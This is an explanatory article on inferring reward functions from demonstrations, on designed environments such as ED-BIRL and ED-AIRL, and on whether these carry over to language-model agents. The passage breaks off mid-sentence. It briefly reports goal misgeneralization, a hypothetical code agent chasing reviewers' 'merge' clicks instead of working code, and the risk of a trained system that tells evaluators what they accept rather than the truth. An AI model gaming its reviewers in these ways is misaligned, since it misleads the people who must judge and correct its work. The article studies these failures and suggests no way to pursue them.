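# Can designed environments identify the intended reward for open-ended language-model agents?

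## Why behaviour leaves the reward ambiguous, and how a designed environment helps

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. A reward function scores outcomes or actions, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Designers use this function as a formal stand-in for what a person wants, but writing one for a task that people care about is hard. Some researchers therefore observe what a person does and infer the reward that would explain it. However, many rewards explain the same behaviour. One remedy is to build an environment in which the candidate rewards favour different actions, then see which action the person takes. Researchers have made this work in small mazes and simulators. It is much less clear that it works for agents built on language models, which take instructions in ordinary prose and act through software on open-ended tasks.

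### The coin and the right-hand wall

The platform game CoinRun gives a simple example of the ambiguity. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the player starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The coin gave a reward of 10, and nothing else gave any reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and reaching it ended the episode. Once the agents were good at this, the researchers put the coin at a random reachable spot, and the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned exactly the same reward in the training levels, and they could be distinguished only when the coin was moved.

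Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. In a new situation, the agent earns little reward because it still acts capably but appears to optimise some reward $R'$ other than the intended $R$. An agent that fell into the first pit would also earn little, but that is a failure of capability. Their formal definition separates the two cases by comparing two explanations of the agent's path. The first is a mixture of goal-directed agents, one for each candidate reward, weighted by a prior (the probabilities given to the candidates before any evidence). The second is a mixture of "devices", which are fixed policies with no goal. A policy misgeneralizes if its reward in the new situation is low and its path is more probable under the goal-directed mixture than under the device mixture. They 

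calculated this in a gridworld with one candidate reward per accessible square. The probability that the misgeneralizing policy was goal-directed was 0.9999, against 0.07 for a policy that had only memorised a route. They concede that in large environments a useful prior is hard to define and the calculation soon becomes intractable.

"Go right" was also only a guess at what the agents had learned, since "go to the wall" fits the runs with the moved coin just as well. Langosco and colleagues therefore built a level with an end wall the agent could pass through, and it did so in all 114 episodes where it reached the wall. This settled the question in favour of "go right", at least for the part of the network that chooses actions. The part that estimates how promising a situation is, however, gave its highest values just in front of the wall. Moving the coin had separated one pair of candidate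 goals, but separating "go right" from "go to the wall" took a second, differently designed level.

### Two kinds of ambiguity

Suppose a person plays the game and an observer wants to learn what she is after. The environment is everything about the task except the reward: the states, the available actions and what each action leads to. A record of her play is called a demonstration. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from demonstrations, assuming that the behaviour roughly maximises it. If she plays only the training levels, she runs right and takes the coin, so the observer cannot tell whether she wanted to go right or to get the coin.

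Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, split this ambiguity into a harmless part, which they call representational, and a part that experiments can remove. Representational ambiguity arises because $R$ and $\alpha R + c$, with $\alpha$ positive, have the same optimal policies in every environment, so there is no need to tell them apart. For example, subtracting 1 from a reward of (1, 2, 3, 4) over four states and dividing by 3 gives (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), which leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged. Amin and Singh call such rewards behaviourally equivalent. They test for equivalence by rescaling both rewards to run from 0 to 1 and checking whether they coincide.

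A reward that is the same in every state makes all behaviour optimal, so no observation rules it out. Amin and Singh do not require an algorithm to recover it.

Amin and Singh prove the claim about added constants only for tasks that never end, where a discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. In such tasks, a constant $c$ per step adds the same total, $c/(1-\gamma)$, to every policy. CoinRun, however, ends when the player reaches the coin. With an extra reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, staying safe forever is worth 100, while the coin is worth 10. Errands for a language-model agent also end, so a bonus or penalty per step changes the agent's incentives.

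The remaining ambiguity is experimental. Two rewards can both make the observed behaviour optimal in this environment but recommend different actions in another, as "get the coin" and "go right" do. Amin and Singh give a maze example in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. This could mean that only x is rewarded, or that another square y has a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever that takes no extra time. When the walls are rearranged, the agent's route shows that y is rewarded too. A further maze puts x at least eleven steps away and y at most four, and the agent goes to y. Because the experimenter controls these distances, the choice also gives a bound on the relative value of the two squares. If the agent stays on the square it reaches and no other square is rewarded, y must be worth at least $\gamma^{7}$ times as much as x, which is about 48%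 at a discount factor of 0.9.

How much does one environment leave open? Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give an exact count for agents that randomise a little, choosing better actions more often. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $nk$ reward numbers to find, and perfect knowledge of the agent's behaviour supplies $n(k-1)$ independent facts. On a ten-by-ten grid with four moves that is 400 unknowns, 300 facts and 100 numbers left free. The free numbers have an interpretation. For any function $v$ over the states, the reward

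$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a|s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,v(s') + v(s)$$

produces exactly the observed behaviour $\pi$, where $T$ gives the probabilities of the next state and $\lambda$ sets how much the agent randomises. Here $v(s)$ is what the agent expects to collect from state $s$ onwards. A choice reflects the immediate reward and the prospects together, and behaviour in one environment gives no way of dividing the sum. Change what the actions lead to and the prospects change while the reward does not, which is why a second, sufficiently different environment can pin the reward down up to a constant. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the one-environment result back to work by the economists Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. It is no quirk of mazes, either. *Learning from Failures* (2025), which applies IRL to language models, notes that earlier attempts to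 do so inherit the same non-identifiability.

The boundary between the two kinds of ambiguity depends on which variables the reward can depend on. Amin and Singh let it depend only on the state. For rewards that may also depend on the next state, Cao and colleagues cite an older result that adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, for any function $\Phi$, leaves optimal behaviour unchanged in every environment. Rewards that differ only by this term can look very different, but no experiment can distinguish them, and there is no need to.

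All of this assumes that the demonstrator understands the environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) drops that assumption for a new environment, while letting the observer see the utility that the agent receives. Its example is a medical system that can predict exactly how well two treatments work on its current patients. Someone then proposes using it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two internal models of the disease fit all of the system's past actions and observations, but the first treatment is better for the new patients under one model and the second is better under the other. The observed behaviour narrows the possibilities, but in this example it rules out neither treatment. For reward inference, this means that a person who does something unexpected in a designed scenario may want something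 unexpected, or may be wrong about what her action will do.

### The loop

If the agent only has to work in the environment where the person gave her demonstrations, it can copy her and the ambiguity does no harm. The reward matters once the environment changes, because the agent then needs it to work out what she would have done. A sensible stopping point, called reward identification, is when all the remaining candidate rewards imply the same behaviour in every environment of interest.

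Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate why one environment seldom gets there. An expert in a maze walks to the nearest of three goal squares and avoids lava. Repeat the same maze a thousand times and the expert visits the same goal a thousand times. By choosing three mazes in succession, each in the light of what the previous ones had shown, their method located all three goals and most of the lava. Their procedure has the learner choose an environment, observe the expert there, revise the estimate and go again until a fixed budget of demonstrations runs out. Written out so that it also covers cases where nobody has a ready list of rewards, the loop has four steps:

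1. List the reward hypotheses, the candidates for what this person wants, and give each a probability.
2. Find a distinguishing scenario, a situation in which at least two live hypotheses recommend different actions.
3. Obtain a human response to it, which may be a demonstration or something cheaper, such as a choice between two outcomes.
4. Update the probabilities and go back to the start.

Suppose a CoinRun player's reward is equally likely to be "get the coin", "go right" or "go to the wall", and she follows it nine times in ten. The experimenter puts the coin on a ledge halfway along. If she fetches it, the odds become 9:1:1 and "get the coin" rises to 82%. If she runs past, "get the coin" drops to about 5% and the other two share the rest equally, since running past fits both. More levels with coins on ledges would never separate those two, so the experimenter has to think of the permeable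 wall. The updating is routine arithmetic, but it takes ingenuity to list the right hypothesis and find the level that tests it.

### Learning the reward, and training an agent to pursue it

In the CoinRun experiment, the designers specified the reward correctly, giving it only for collecting the coin, but the agents still learned to move right. Discussions of designed environments often conflate knowing what a person wants with producing an agent that pursues it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three objectives: the ideal objective is what the designers have in mind, the design objective is the scoring function they train with, and the revealed objective is the one that best describes what the system then does. Learning the reward narrows the gap between the ideal and design objectives, but training still has to close the gap between the design and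 revealed objectives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same distinction. It illustrates a bad design objective with an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems more convincing to human evaluators but no more correct, and it illustrates bad generalisation with the coin experiment.

Several experiments by Shah and colleagues show that a correct reward does not guarantee that an agent learns the intended goal. In one gridworld, agents received a reward of 1 for each apple and −1 for each collision with a monster. Shields gave protection but no reward. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields in longer episodes after the monsters were gone, and so ate fewer apples. Training had included evidence that separated the two goals, because the agents were rewarded for apples and never for shields.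 In a 3D world, an agent that had learned to follow an expert partner kept following a partner that did everything wrong, even though it could observe its own reward falling.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for honesty in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their setting, developers train a system to answer questions and can check the answers only against things they observe themselves. An honest system and a system that predicts what the evaluator would accept give identical answers throughout training, so no strategy that depends only on feedback about behaviour is guaranteed to produce the honest one, even when the feedback is never wrong. The theorem does not establish how often training would produce the other system instead.

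Work on the training problem can assume that the reward problem is already solved. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. Its method trains agents on levels where this does not hold, and the paper acknowledges that this requires a reliable reward signal for the true goal in those levels. Someone who is still trying to find out what the true goal is does not have that signal.

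Kleine Buening and colleagues also point out that a training method can run through thousands of generated environments because only a program has to act in them, while a method that learns from people has a handful of rounds. After a failure, it can be hard to tell whether the design objective was wrong or the model learned the wrong goal despite a sound objective. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues leave the cause undecided. They suspected goal misgeneralization, since the model might have met mostly innocuous questions in training, but they also note that the people who rated its answers were told to put helpfulness first, which could mean that the design objective itself favoured the advice.

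### Open-ended language-model agents

Here, an open-ended language-model agent is a system built on a language model that receives its goal as free text, acts through tools such as a browser, a code editor or an email account, and works on tasks with many steps. No fixed list of states describes its world. A scenario is one concrete situation the agent faces, with its instruction, files, tools and people.

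Behaviour also leaves the reward ambiguous for language models. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues in which it evaluated expressions such as x + y − 3 after asking the user for the unknown values. Every sample had exactly two unknowns. Given 6 + 2, the model responded with a question about the value of 6. The samples fit both "ask for what is missing" and "ask something before answering", and an expression without unknowns distinguishes the two. That test was easy to find because the number of unknowns was the only thing to vary. Shah and colleagues also imagine an agent that writes software changes, which human programmers then merge or reject. The agent might be pursuing working features or clicks on the "merge" button, and its record would look the same either way as long as useful code is the best way to get clicks. Distinguishing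 these goals would require a faulty change that a reviewer is likely to merge, and someone would have to think of the second goal before looking for such a change.

Mistakes can do more harm in long tasks. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, observes that even a small difference between the intended and the learned objective can affect many later actions before anyone detects it.

Each of the first three steps of the loop is difficult here. Nobody can list all the reward hypotheses, because any sentence about what the person might want is a candidate. There are too many scenarios to search, because every combination of instruction, files, tools and people makes a new one. Human demonstrations are slow to collect, because a single one may take a skilled person hours.

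## How the method works in mazes and simulators

The second step of the loop is to find a situation in which the remaining hypotheses disagree. A person who understands CoinRun can invent one, but an algorithm choosing among thousands of mazes needs a score to rank them. Kleine Buening and colleagues use Bayesian regret, which is roughly the reward a learner should expect to lose in an environment because it does not yet know what the person wants. They request the next demonstration in the environment where that expected loss is largest.

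### Ranking environments by regret

A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. Let $V^{\pi}_{R,T}$ be the discounted reward that $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $T$ if the person's reward is $R$, and let $V^{*}_{R,T}$ be the most that any policy could collect there. The loss from using $\pi$ is the difference between them:

$$\ell_R(T,\pi) = V^{*}_{R,T} - V^{\pi}_{R,T}$$

The learner does not know $R$. It has only a probability distribution $P$ over candidate rewards, which starts as the prior and becomes the posterior once demonstrations come in. Averaging the loss over that distribution gives the Bayesian regret, and the method picks the environment $T^{*}$ that solves a "maximin" problem:

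$$\mathrm{BR}_P(T,\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{R\sim P}\big[\ell_R(T,\pi)\big], \qquad T^{*} = \arg\max_{T}\,\min_{\pi}\,\mathrm{BR}_P(T,\pi)$$

For each environment, the inner part of the formula gives the single policy that loses least on average across the candidate rewards. That policy can adapt to the maze's layout, but it has to work for all the candidates at once, so any remaining loss comes from not knowing the reward. The outer part then selects the environment where this loss is highest.

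In the inner minimisation, the policy with the least regret is the optimal policy for the average reward $\bar{R}$ under current beliefs, because expected return is linear in the reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that if the largest regret is zero, the optimal policy for $\bar{R}$ is also optimal for the true reward in every available environment, provided the true reward is among the candidates that still have positive probability. This is reward identification as defined earlier, restricted to the environments the learner can choose from.

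To calculate regret in the coin example, we can give "get the coin" and "go right" a probability of 1/2 each, count reaching the goal as 1, and ignore discounting. The player starts in the middle, and the level ends as soon as she reaches the coin or the right-hand end. If the coin is at the right-hand end, running right collects 1 under both hypotheses, so the regret is 0 and a demonstration would not help tell them apart. If the coin is at the left-hand end, running left collects 1 under "get the coin" and 0 under "go right". The expected regret is 0.5, and neither running right nor choosing at random lowers it. The algorithm therefore selects the level with the coin on the left.

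Now suppose the expert follows her true goal 90% of the time, and she runs left. The probability of "get the coin" becomes

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.9}{0.5\times 0.9 + 0.5\times 0.1} = 0.90$$

The regret of the same level falls to 0.1, because running left is now a mistake only if the less likely hypothesis is true. A second run to the left raises the probability to about 0.99 and cuts the regret to about 0.01. If she instead runs right the second time, the two demonstrations cancel out and the probability returns to 0.5.

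In a conference talk, Kleine Buening and colleagues work through a case with unequal beliefs and a discount factor of 0.9. One reward has probability 0.3 and the other 0.7. In one maze the best-guess route collects $\gamma^6$ whichever reward is true, so the regret is 0. In the other maze it serves the likelier reward and collects nothing under the less likely one, which would have allowed $\gamma^{12}$. The regret there is $0.3 \times 0.9^{12}$, or about 0.085. (The slide gives 0.06, apparently a slip, but the second maze wins either way.)

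### Why regret and not entropy

A more familiar method is to choose the experiment with the largest expected drop in entropy, a measure of how uncertain the beliefs are. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and Nitschke, Ankile and colleagues, in *AMBER*, choose environments in a similar way. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that some uncertainty does no harm. If no sensible route in any available maze crosses a certain square, a demonstration used only to learn whether that square is worth −0.2 or −0.5 is wasted.

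The two criteria can also rank useful environments differently, because regret depends on the stakes as well as the probabilities. Suppose one environment tests a hypothesis that has only a 5% probability, but ignoring it if it is true would lose 10 units of reward. Another divides the hypotheses into two equally probable groups, but a wrong guess between them would lose only 0.5 units. The regret is up to 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second, even though a perfectly reliable answer would give about 0.29 bits of information in the first and a full bit in the second. Regret seems the better guide for someone who worries about rare but serious misunderstandings. However, it requires all the candidate rewards to be on a common scale, because doubling the numbers in one candidate doubles its weight in the choice of environment.

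Another advantage is that the selected mazes tend to be solvable. If walls cut off every goal, all policies collect about the same reward and the regret is close to zero, so the algorithm skips such mazes. However, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) find in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that unsolvable mazes can still be informative.

### The softmax model of the person

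To learn from a demonstration, the algorithm needs a probability for each action under each candidate reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the standard softmax model, also known as Boltzmann rationality, in which better actions are more likely but mistakes happen:

$$\pi_{R,T}(a\mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(c\,Q^{*}_{R,T}(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(c\,Q^{*}_{R,T}(s,a')\big)}$$

Here $Q^{*}_{R,T}(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and $c$ sets how reliable the person is. With a gap of 1 between two actions, a $c$ of about 2.2 gives the 90% of the coin example. Halve the value of the goal and the same person gets it right only 75% of the time, so the model treats people as more careless when less is at stake. The posterior multiplies these probabilities over every step of every demonstration, each computed in the environment $T_i$ where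 the demonstration $\tau_i$ took place:

$$P(R\mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; P(R)\prod_{i}\;\prod_{(s,a)\in\tau_i}\pi_{R,T_i}(a\mid s)$$

Multiplying the evidence in this way makes several environments useful together, because a reward has to explain the person's behaviour in all of them.

A wrong model of the person does little harm if the only error is in $c$. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a learner with the wrong $c$ still ranks policies in the right order, but that no other kind of error in the softmax model is guaranteed to preserve that order. Systematic mistakes by the person are more serious. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a short-sighted person in a gridworld who looks at most four steps ahead, so she heads for a reward at the bottom of the grid without seeing another at the top. A softmax learner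 assumes that she considered both, and infers that the bottom one cannot be worth much less. The same thing would happen in the coin level if the player had not noticed the coin. Each run to the right would count 9 to 1 in favour of "go right", and repeating the level would make the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

Researchers disagree about how far this undermines reward inference in general. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that when actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can make the inferred reward badly wrong, whatever the set of demonstrations. But their proof assumes that the person is biased at exactly the actions in the data, which they consider unlikely in practice. They also show that under a smoothness condition called strong log-concavity, the expected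 error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. Their experiments in gridworlds and in the game Lunar Lander, where real people gave the demonstrations, fit this more optimistic result.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) call the smoothness condition opaque and point out that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, which is usually false. They also object to measuring error by the numerical distance between rewards, because two rewards can be close and still rank policies in opposite orders. Using a measure based on the ranking of policies, they conclude that very mild errors in the model of the person can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. The objection about uniqueness is especially strong here, because the purpose of designed environments is to narrow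 down the many rewards that fit behaviour in a single environment. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) points out that if the softmax model cannot explain what people do when their reward is known, it cannot recover the reward from what they do. One could therefore give people a stated goal and check whether the model predicts their behaviour before relying on it to infer unstated goals.

The environment design experiments do not test this part of the method, because every expert in them is simulated. In the mazes, the expert even follows the kind of model that the learner assumes.

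### Finding goals in a maze

The full procedure for small problems is called ED-BIRL (environment design with Bayesian IRL). In each round it draws a sample of rewards from the posterior and finds the maximin environment for that sample. If the designer can set the transitions in each square independently, by adding or removing obstacles, a variant of value iteration, the standard method for solving small decision problems, can replace a search through whole mazes one at a time. It goes through the squares repeatedly and picks for each one the transitions that most increase the regret.

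The main test was the maze with three goals and lava. Each goal square was worth 1 and each lava square −1. The learner could move only the obstacles, not the goals or the lava. A discount factor of 0.9 gave the expert reason to take the shortest path to a goal. Kleine Buening and colleagues compared ED-BIRL with two alternatives, giving each three rounds of two demonstrations. One alternative kept the maze fixed, and the other put an obstacle on each square with probability 0.3. All three used the same inference method.

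Unlike ED-BIRL, neither alternative found all three goals. Some of the random mazes had no solution, so the learner could learn nothing from the demonstrations there. In a second version of the maze, each alternative found only one goal. The researchers then gave the random method eight rounds and allowed only mazes that did not trap the expert, but it still missed some of the goals because the shortest path kept leading to the one in the top right corner, even as the walls changed. The maze results are pictures of a few runs, so they show that ED-BIRL can work but not how often it does.

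A larger test used five randomly generated problems, each with 50 states and 4 actions. The learner saw one demonstration in each of ten rounds. The researchers then scored the inferred reward in 500 new environments and averaged the results over the five problems. ED-BIRL had lower loss than both alternatives throughout. It even did slightly better than the fixed-environment method when tested in that fixed environment, presumably because demonstrations in other environments revealed information that repeated demonstrations in one environment did not.

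### Continuous control

ED-BIRL is too slow for problems with continuous positions and speeds. For these, Kleine Buening and colleagues built an approximate version, ED-AIRL, on adversarial IRL. In adversarial IRL, one network generates behaviour while another, the discriminator, learns to tell it from the expert's, and the reward comes from the discriminator. To combine several environments, the discriminator for environment $i$ contains the function

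$$f_i(s,s') = g(s) + \gamma h_i(s') - h_i(s)$$

where $g$ is a reward shared by all the environments and $h_i$ belongs to one of them. The terms in $h_i$ have the form that leaves optimal behaviour unchanged, so they can absorb what is peculiar to one environment and leave the common goal in $g$.

ED-AIRL estimates a reward from each environment separately and treats these estimates as equally likely candidates, in place of a true posterior. It also fits a best guess to all the demonstrations together, then selects the environment in which that guess does worst when judged by the separate estimates. The method therefore doesn't need a list of candidates in advance. However, the separate estimates may differ because the reward is ambiguous or because the estimation is noisy, and the algorithm cannot distinguish the two causes. Kleine Buening and colleagues report that adversarial IRL was indeed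 unstable in their experiments.

The researchers tested ED-AIRL on a continuous maze, where the agent collects targets in any order, and on four simulated robots from the MuJoCo physics engine. For each task they made 20 demonstration environments and 10 separate test environments by adding walls to the maze or changing gravity and the robots' bodies. Every method received 50 demonstrations. ED-AIRL could spread them over five environments, or ten for the maze, starting with the unmodified one. DR-AIRL used the same inference but chose its environments at random, and plain AIRL saw all 50 demonstrations in the unmodified environment. The researchers then trained a new policy on each inferred reward in each test environment and scored it by the true reward.

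There were also three imitation methods, which learn a policy without inferring a reward. Behavioural cloning copies the expert's action in each state, and GAIL trains a policy until a discriminator cannot distinguish its behaviour from the expert's. Both used only the unmodified environment, while RIME was designed to learn a robust policy from demonstrations in several environments. The scores below are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100, and the ± values are standard errors.

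| Method | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ED-AIRL (selected environments) | 71 ± 2 | 52 ± 4 | 35 ± 13 | 69 ± 12 | −86 ± 5 |
| DR-AIRL (random environments) | 53 ± 12 | 56 ± 4 | 40 ± 11 | 53 ± 5 | −95 ± 3 |
| AIRL (one environment) | 52 ± 7 | 34 ± 4 | 16 ± 7 | 44 ± 8 | −97 ± 5 |
| RIME | −52 ± 3 | 53 ± 2 | −11 ± 9 | −4 ± 1 | −45 ± 8 |
| GAIL | 17 ± 1 | 34 ± 1 | −6 ± 1 | 110 ± 1 | 75 ± 4 |
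| Behavioural cloning | 22 ± 0 | 27 ± 1 | −14 ± 1 | 130 ± 1 | 69 ± 1 |

(The cloning score for Hopper comes from the detailed results in the appendix. The main text has −6, which looks like a copying error.)

Environment design helped most clearly in the maze. ED-AIRL improved with more demonstrations, levelling off at about 65% of expert performance after 25, while plain AIRL barely improved. They differed because of the rewards they learned. In the unmodified maze, the expert always collected the right-hand target first, then the middle one, then the left one, and AIRL inferred a reward for that order. If a wall blocked the right-hand target, this reward penalised the agent for collecting the others. The reward from ED-AIRL did not favour any order. In its five runs, ED-AIRL also avoided an environment in which the agent could not move, where every policy produces the same behaviour.

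The robot results are more mixed. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, DR-AIRL, which uses random environments, scored slightly higher on the test sets than ED-AIRL, which selects them. ED-AIRL scored higher on the maze, Swimmer and Ant test sets, but each gap is less than twice its standard error, with only five runs for the maze and ten for each robot. The experiments give stronger evidence that varied demonstrations help than that an algorithm must select the variations. On Hopper, both multi-environment versions of AIRL beat the single-environment version by about 20 points, a gap of more than three standard errors. The discrete maze, where random variation kept leading to the same corner, suggests that selection should matter most when few of the available environments would change the expert's decision.

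On Swimmer, imitation did better than every method that inferred a reward, because the copied behaviour still worked under different gravity and with different bodies, without any knowledge of the goal. Imitation also did better on Ant, but there the inference method, adversarial IRL, failed in every environment, so selecting environments could not help. Adversarial IRL was already known to perform poorly on the standard Ant task, and all three variants of it scored below a random policy.

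### What the algorithm needs

The algorithm needs a set of environments it can search, a solver that finds the optimal policy for every candidate reward in each environment, and enough computing power to run the solver many times. These requirements matter when extending the method to language-model agents.

The set of environments is the easiest part to carry over to language-model agents. ED-AIRL needed only simulators, and 20 prepared environments were enough for the experiments. The framework also allows a designer to build new ones between rounds. Someone could similarly prepare a set of simulated inboxes and code repositories, or generate scenarios automatically. In the discrete maze, the search could change one square at a time. That shortcut isn't available for emails, because an email has no fixed list of alternatives and changing it may alter what every later action leads to. The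 guarantee also covers only the environments in the set. If the reward hypotheses agree on what the agent should do in all of them, the regret is zero and the learner would stop, even though a situation outside the set might still separate the hypotheses.

The main thing a language-model agent's setting lacks is a solver. In a small maze, value iteration finds the best possible return for every reward, and both halves of the method depend on that calculation. Regret compares a policy with the best one, and the softmax model needs the value of each action to work out how likely that action was. For a task such as preparing a report that a manager will find useful, nobody can compute the best possible report under each hypothesis about the reward, or say how much worse the second-best one is.

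Training a separate agent for each hypothesis would be a crude substitute, and it would take a prohibitive amount of computation. In round $k$, ED-AIRL has $k-1$ separate estimates and one best guess, so it solves $k$ optimisation problems for every environment it considers. The total therefore grows with the square of the number of rounds. Five rounds with five environments considered in each selection require 70 policy optimisations, and ten rounds with ten environments require 540, not counting the work of inferring the rewards. The five-round runs on the simulated robots took between half a day and a full day on one machine.

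That is practical for small simulated tasks. *Agentick* (2026), a benchmark of 37 such tasks, reports that training one agent with reinforcement learning takes about 4 GPU-hours per task, so 70 optimisations would take around 280 GPU-hours. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that one training run takes about 72 hours on four GPUs for an agent built on a language model with 8 billion parameters. Seventy such runs would take around 20,000 GPU-hours, or 210 days on the same four GPUs, to choose the scenarios for five rounds of demonstrations. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different GPUs, but the second total is about 70 times the first, so the gap would still be large even if the estimate were well off.

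Writing each hypothesis into the prompt of one existing model and comparing what it does would avoid the retraining and take far less compute, but the resulting policies would no longer be optimal. If the model handles one hypothesis competently and another badly, its actions will differ for reasons unrelated to what the person wants, and the algorithm could wrongly treat the scenario as one that distinguishes the hypotheses.

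## How many demonstrations and environments are needed

Even with unlimited computing power, the method needs a person to act in the scenarios it selects, and that person's time is limited. Theorists have calculated how many demonstrations this takes under various assumptions, and their answers differ widely. For a reward with a thousand unknown values, one theorem puts the number at seven, while another gives an upper bound of 19 million. Most of the gap comes from differences in what counts as a demonstration and who chooses the environments.

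### The least that any method could need

Suppose there are a million equally likely reward hypotheses, and the person answers yes-or-no questions without error. Each answer splits the hypotheses into two groups, so 19 answers can distinguish at most 524,288 of them, and a method that is sure to find the right one needs at least 20, however it designs the scenarios. If the person answers wrongly one time in ten, each answer carries at most 0.53 bits of information instead of one, and the minimum rises to about 38 answers on average.

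Fewer demonstrations and environments are needed if some hypotheses about the reward are much likelier than others at the start, or if many of them recommend the same actions everywhere and so don't need to be told apart. Richer responses also help, since a choice among four equally likely routes gives two bits of information.

The same arithmetic applies to continuous rewards. Suppose each state's unknown reward lies between −1 and 1, and the learner must estimate every one to within 0.01. Each state then has 100 possible intervals, so identifying the right one takes about 6.6 bits. For 1,000 states with unrelated rewards, the total is about 6,600 bits, so the learner needs at least about 6,600 yes-or-no answers.

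### If the learner can build any environment

Amin and Singh show how a learner could collect this information if it could make any action lead to any state. Their algorithm first looks for the best state. It pairs the states and lets the person either stay in each state or move to its partner. If she stays, that state is worth at least as much as its partner. Each environment tests every pair at once and eliminates half the candidates, so the learner needs about $\log_2 d$ environments to find the best of $d$ states, and as many again to find the worst.

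The algorithm then measures the other states against these two. In each state the person can stay, or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best one otherwise. The next environment makes the gamble less attractive if she gambled and more attractive if she stayed. Each round halves the range of values that each state could have. The whole procedure takes $O(\log(d/\epsilon))$ environments, or about 26 for 1,000 states and an accuracy of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

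*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) removes the dependence on $d$. It assumes that a person has a lasting reward that she brings to every task, and that each task adds a known reward, which the learner can choose. For a driver, the known reward might be for completing a parallel park, and the lasting reward would include not boxing in the neighbouring cars. In the proof, the person can either stay in a state forever or move to a reference state worth 0. If the learner adds −0.5 to a state and she still stays, the state is worth at least 0.5 to her. Each such test halves the range of possible values, so seven tests narrow a range of −1 to 1 to an accuracy of 0.01. The learner can test every state in parallel, so the theorem requires only $O(\log(1/\epsilon))$ demonstrations to reach accuracy $\epsilon$.

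The number of demonstrations is logarithmic, but each demonstration is large. Here, one demonstration reveals the person's complete policy from random starting points, which means her choice in every state. With 1,000 states, the seven demonstrations contain about 7,000 binary decisions. The minimum is 6,600, so few of them are unnecessary, but a person may still have to make them one at a time. At ten seconds each, this would take her 19 hours. If each decision required an hour of skilled work, it would take about three and a half working years. The proof also assumes that she never makes a mistake. After one wrong answer, the search stays in the wrong half of the range.

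### Two environments, observed perfectly

Cao and colleagues need only two environments, provided these are different enough. Behaviour in one environment leaves one free number $v(s)$ per state, as the first section explained. If the same person acts in a second environment with policy $\tilde\pi$, transitions $\tilde T$ and discount factor $\tilde\gamma$, her reward is the same in both, so it cancels when we subtract one formula from the other:

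$$\lambda\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\tilde\pi(a|s)} = \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,v(s') - v(s) - \tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde T(s'|s,a)\,\tilde v(s') + \tilde v(s)$$

There is one such equation for every state and action, so a ten-by-ten grid with four moves gives 400 equations in 200 unknowns. If the environments differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to an added constant. A difference in the discount factor alone can be enough.

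This result assumes that the learner knows the exact probability of every action in both environments, and an exact probability can carry any amount of information. But if the person picks an action 1% of the time, estimating that probability from her behaviour to within about 10% of its true value requires watching her in that state roughly 10,000 times. Cao and colleagues also warn that when the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can produce large errors in the reward.

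More demonstrations from one environment do not make up for the lack of a second environment. In *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024) prove that a polynomial number of demonstrations from one environment is enough to estimate the whole set of rewards that fit the behaviour, and that no method could do much better. But their algorithms do not identify which of these rewards is the intended one, and the guarantees extend to another environment only if it is sufficiently similar.

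### When the tasks arrive on their own

An assistant usually can't choose its tasks. Amin and colleagues model this by letting an adversary choose them. The agent proposes a policy for each task, and the person gives a demonstration only if that policy would lose more than $\epsilon$ compared with the best one. Amin and colleagues count how often the agent makes this mistake.

Their algorithm keeps an ellipsoid of rewards that are still possible and acts on the one at its centre. A mistake shows that the true reward lies on one side of a plane through the centre, so the algorithm discards the other half and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what remains. In high dimensions this new ellipsoid is only slightly smaller than the old one, because it has to cover the corners of the cut. The number of mistakes is at most

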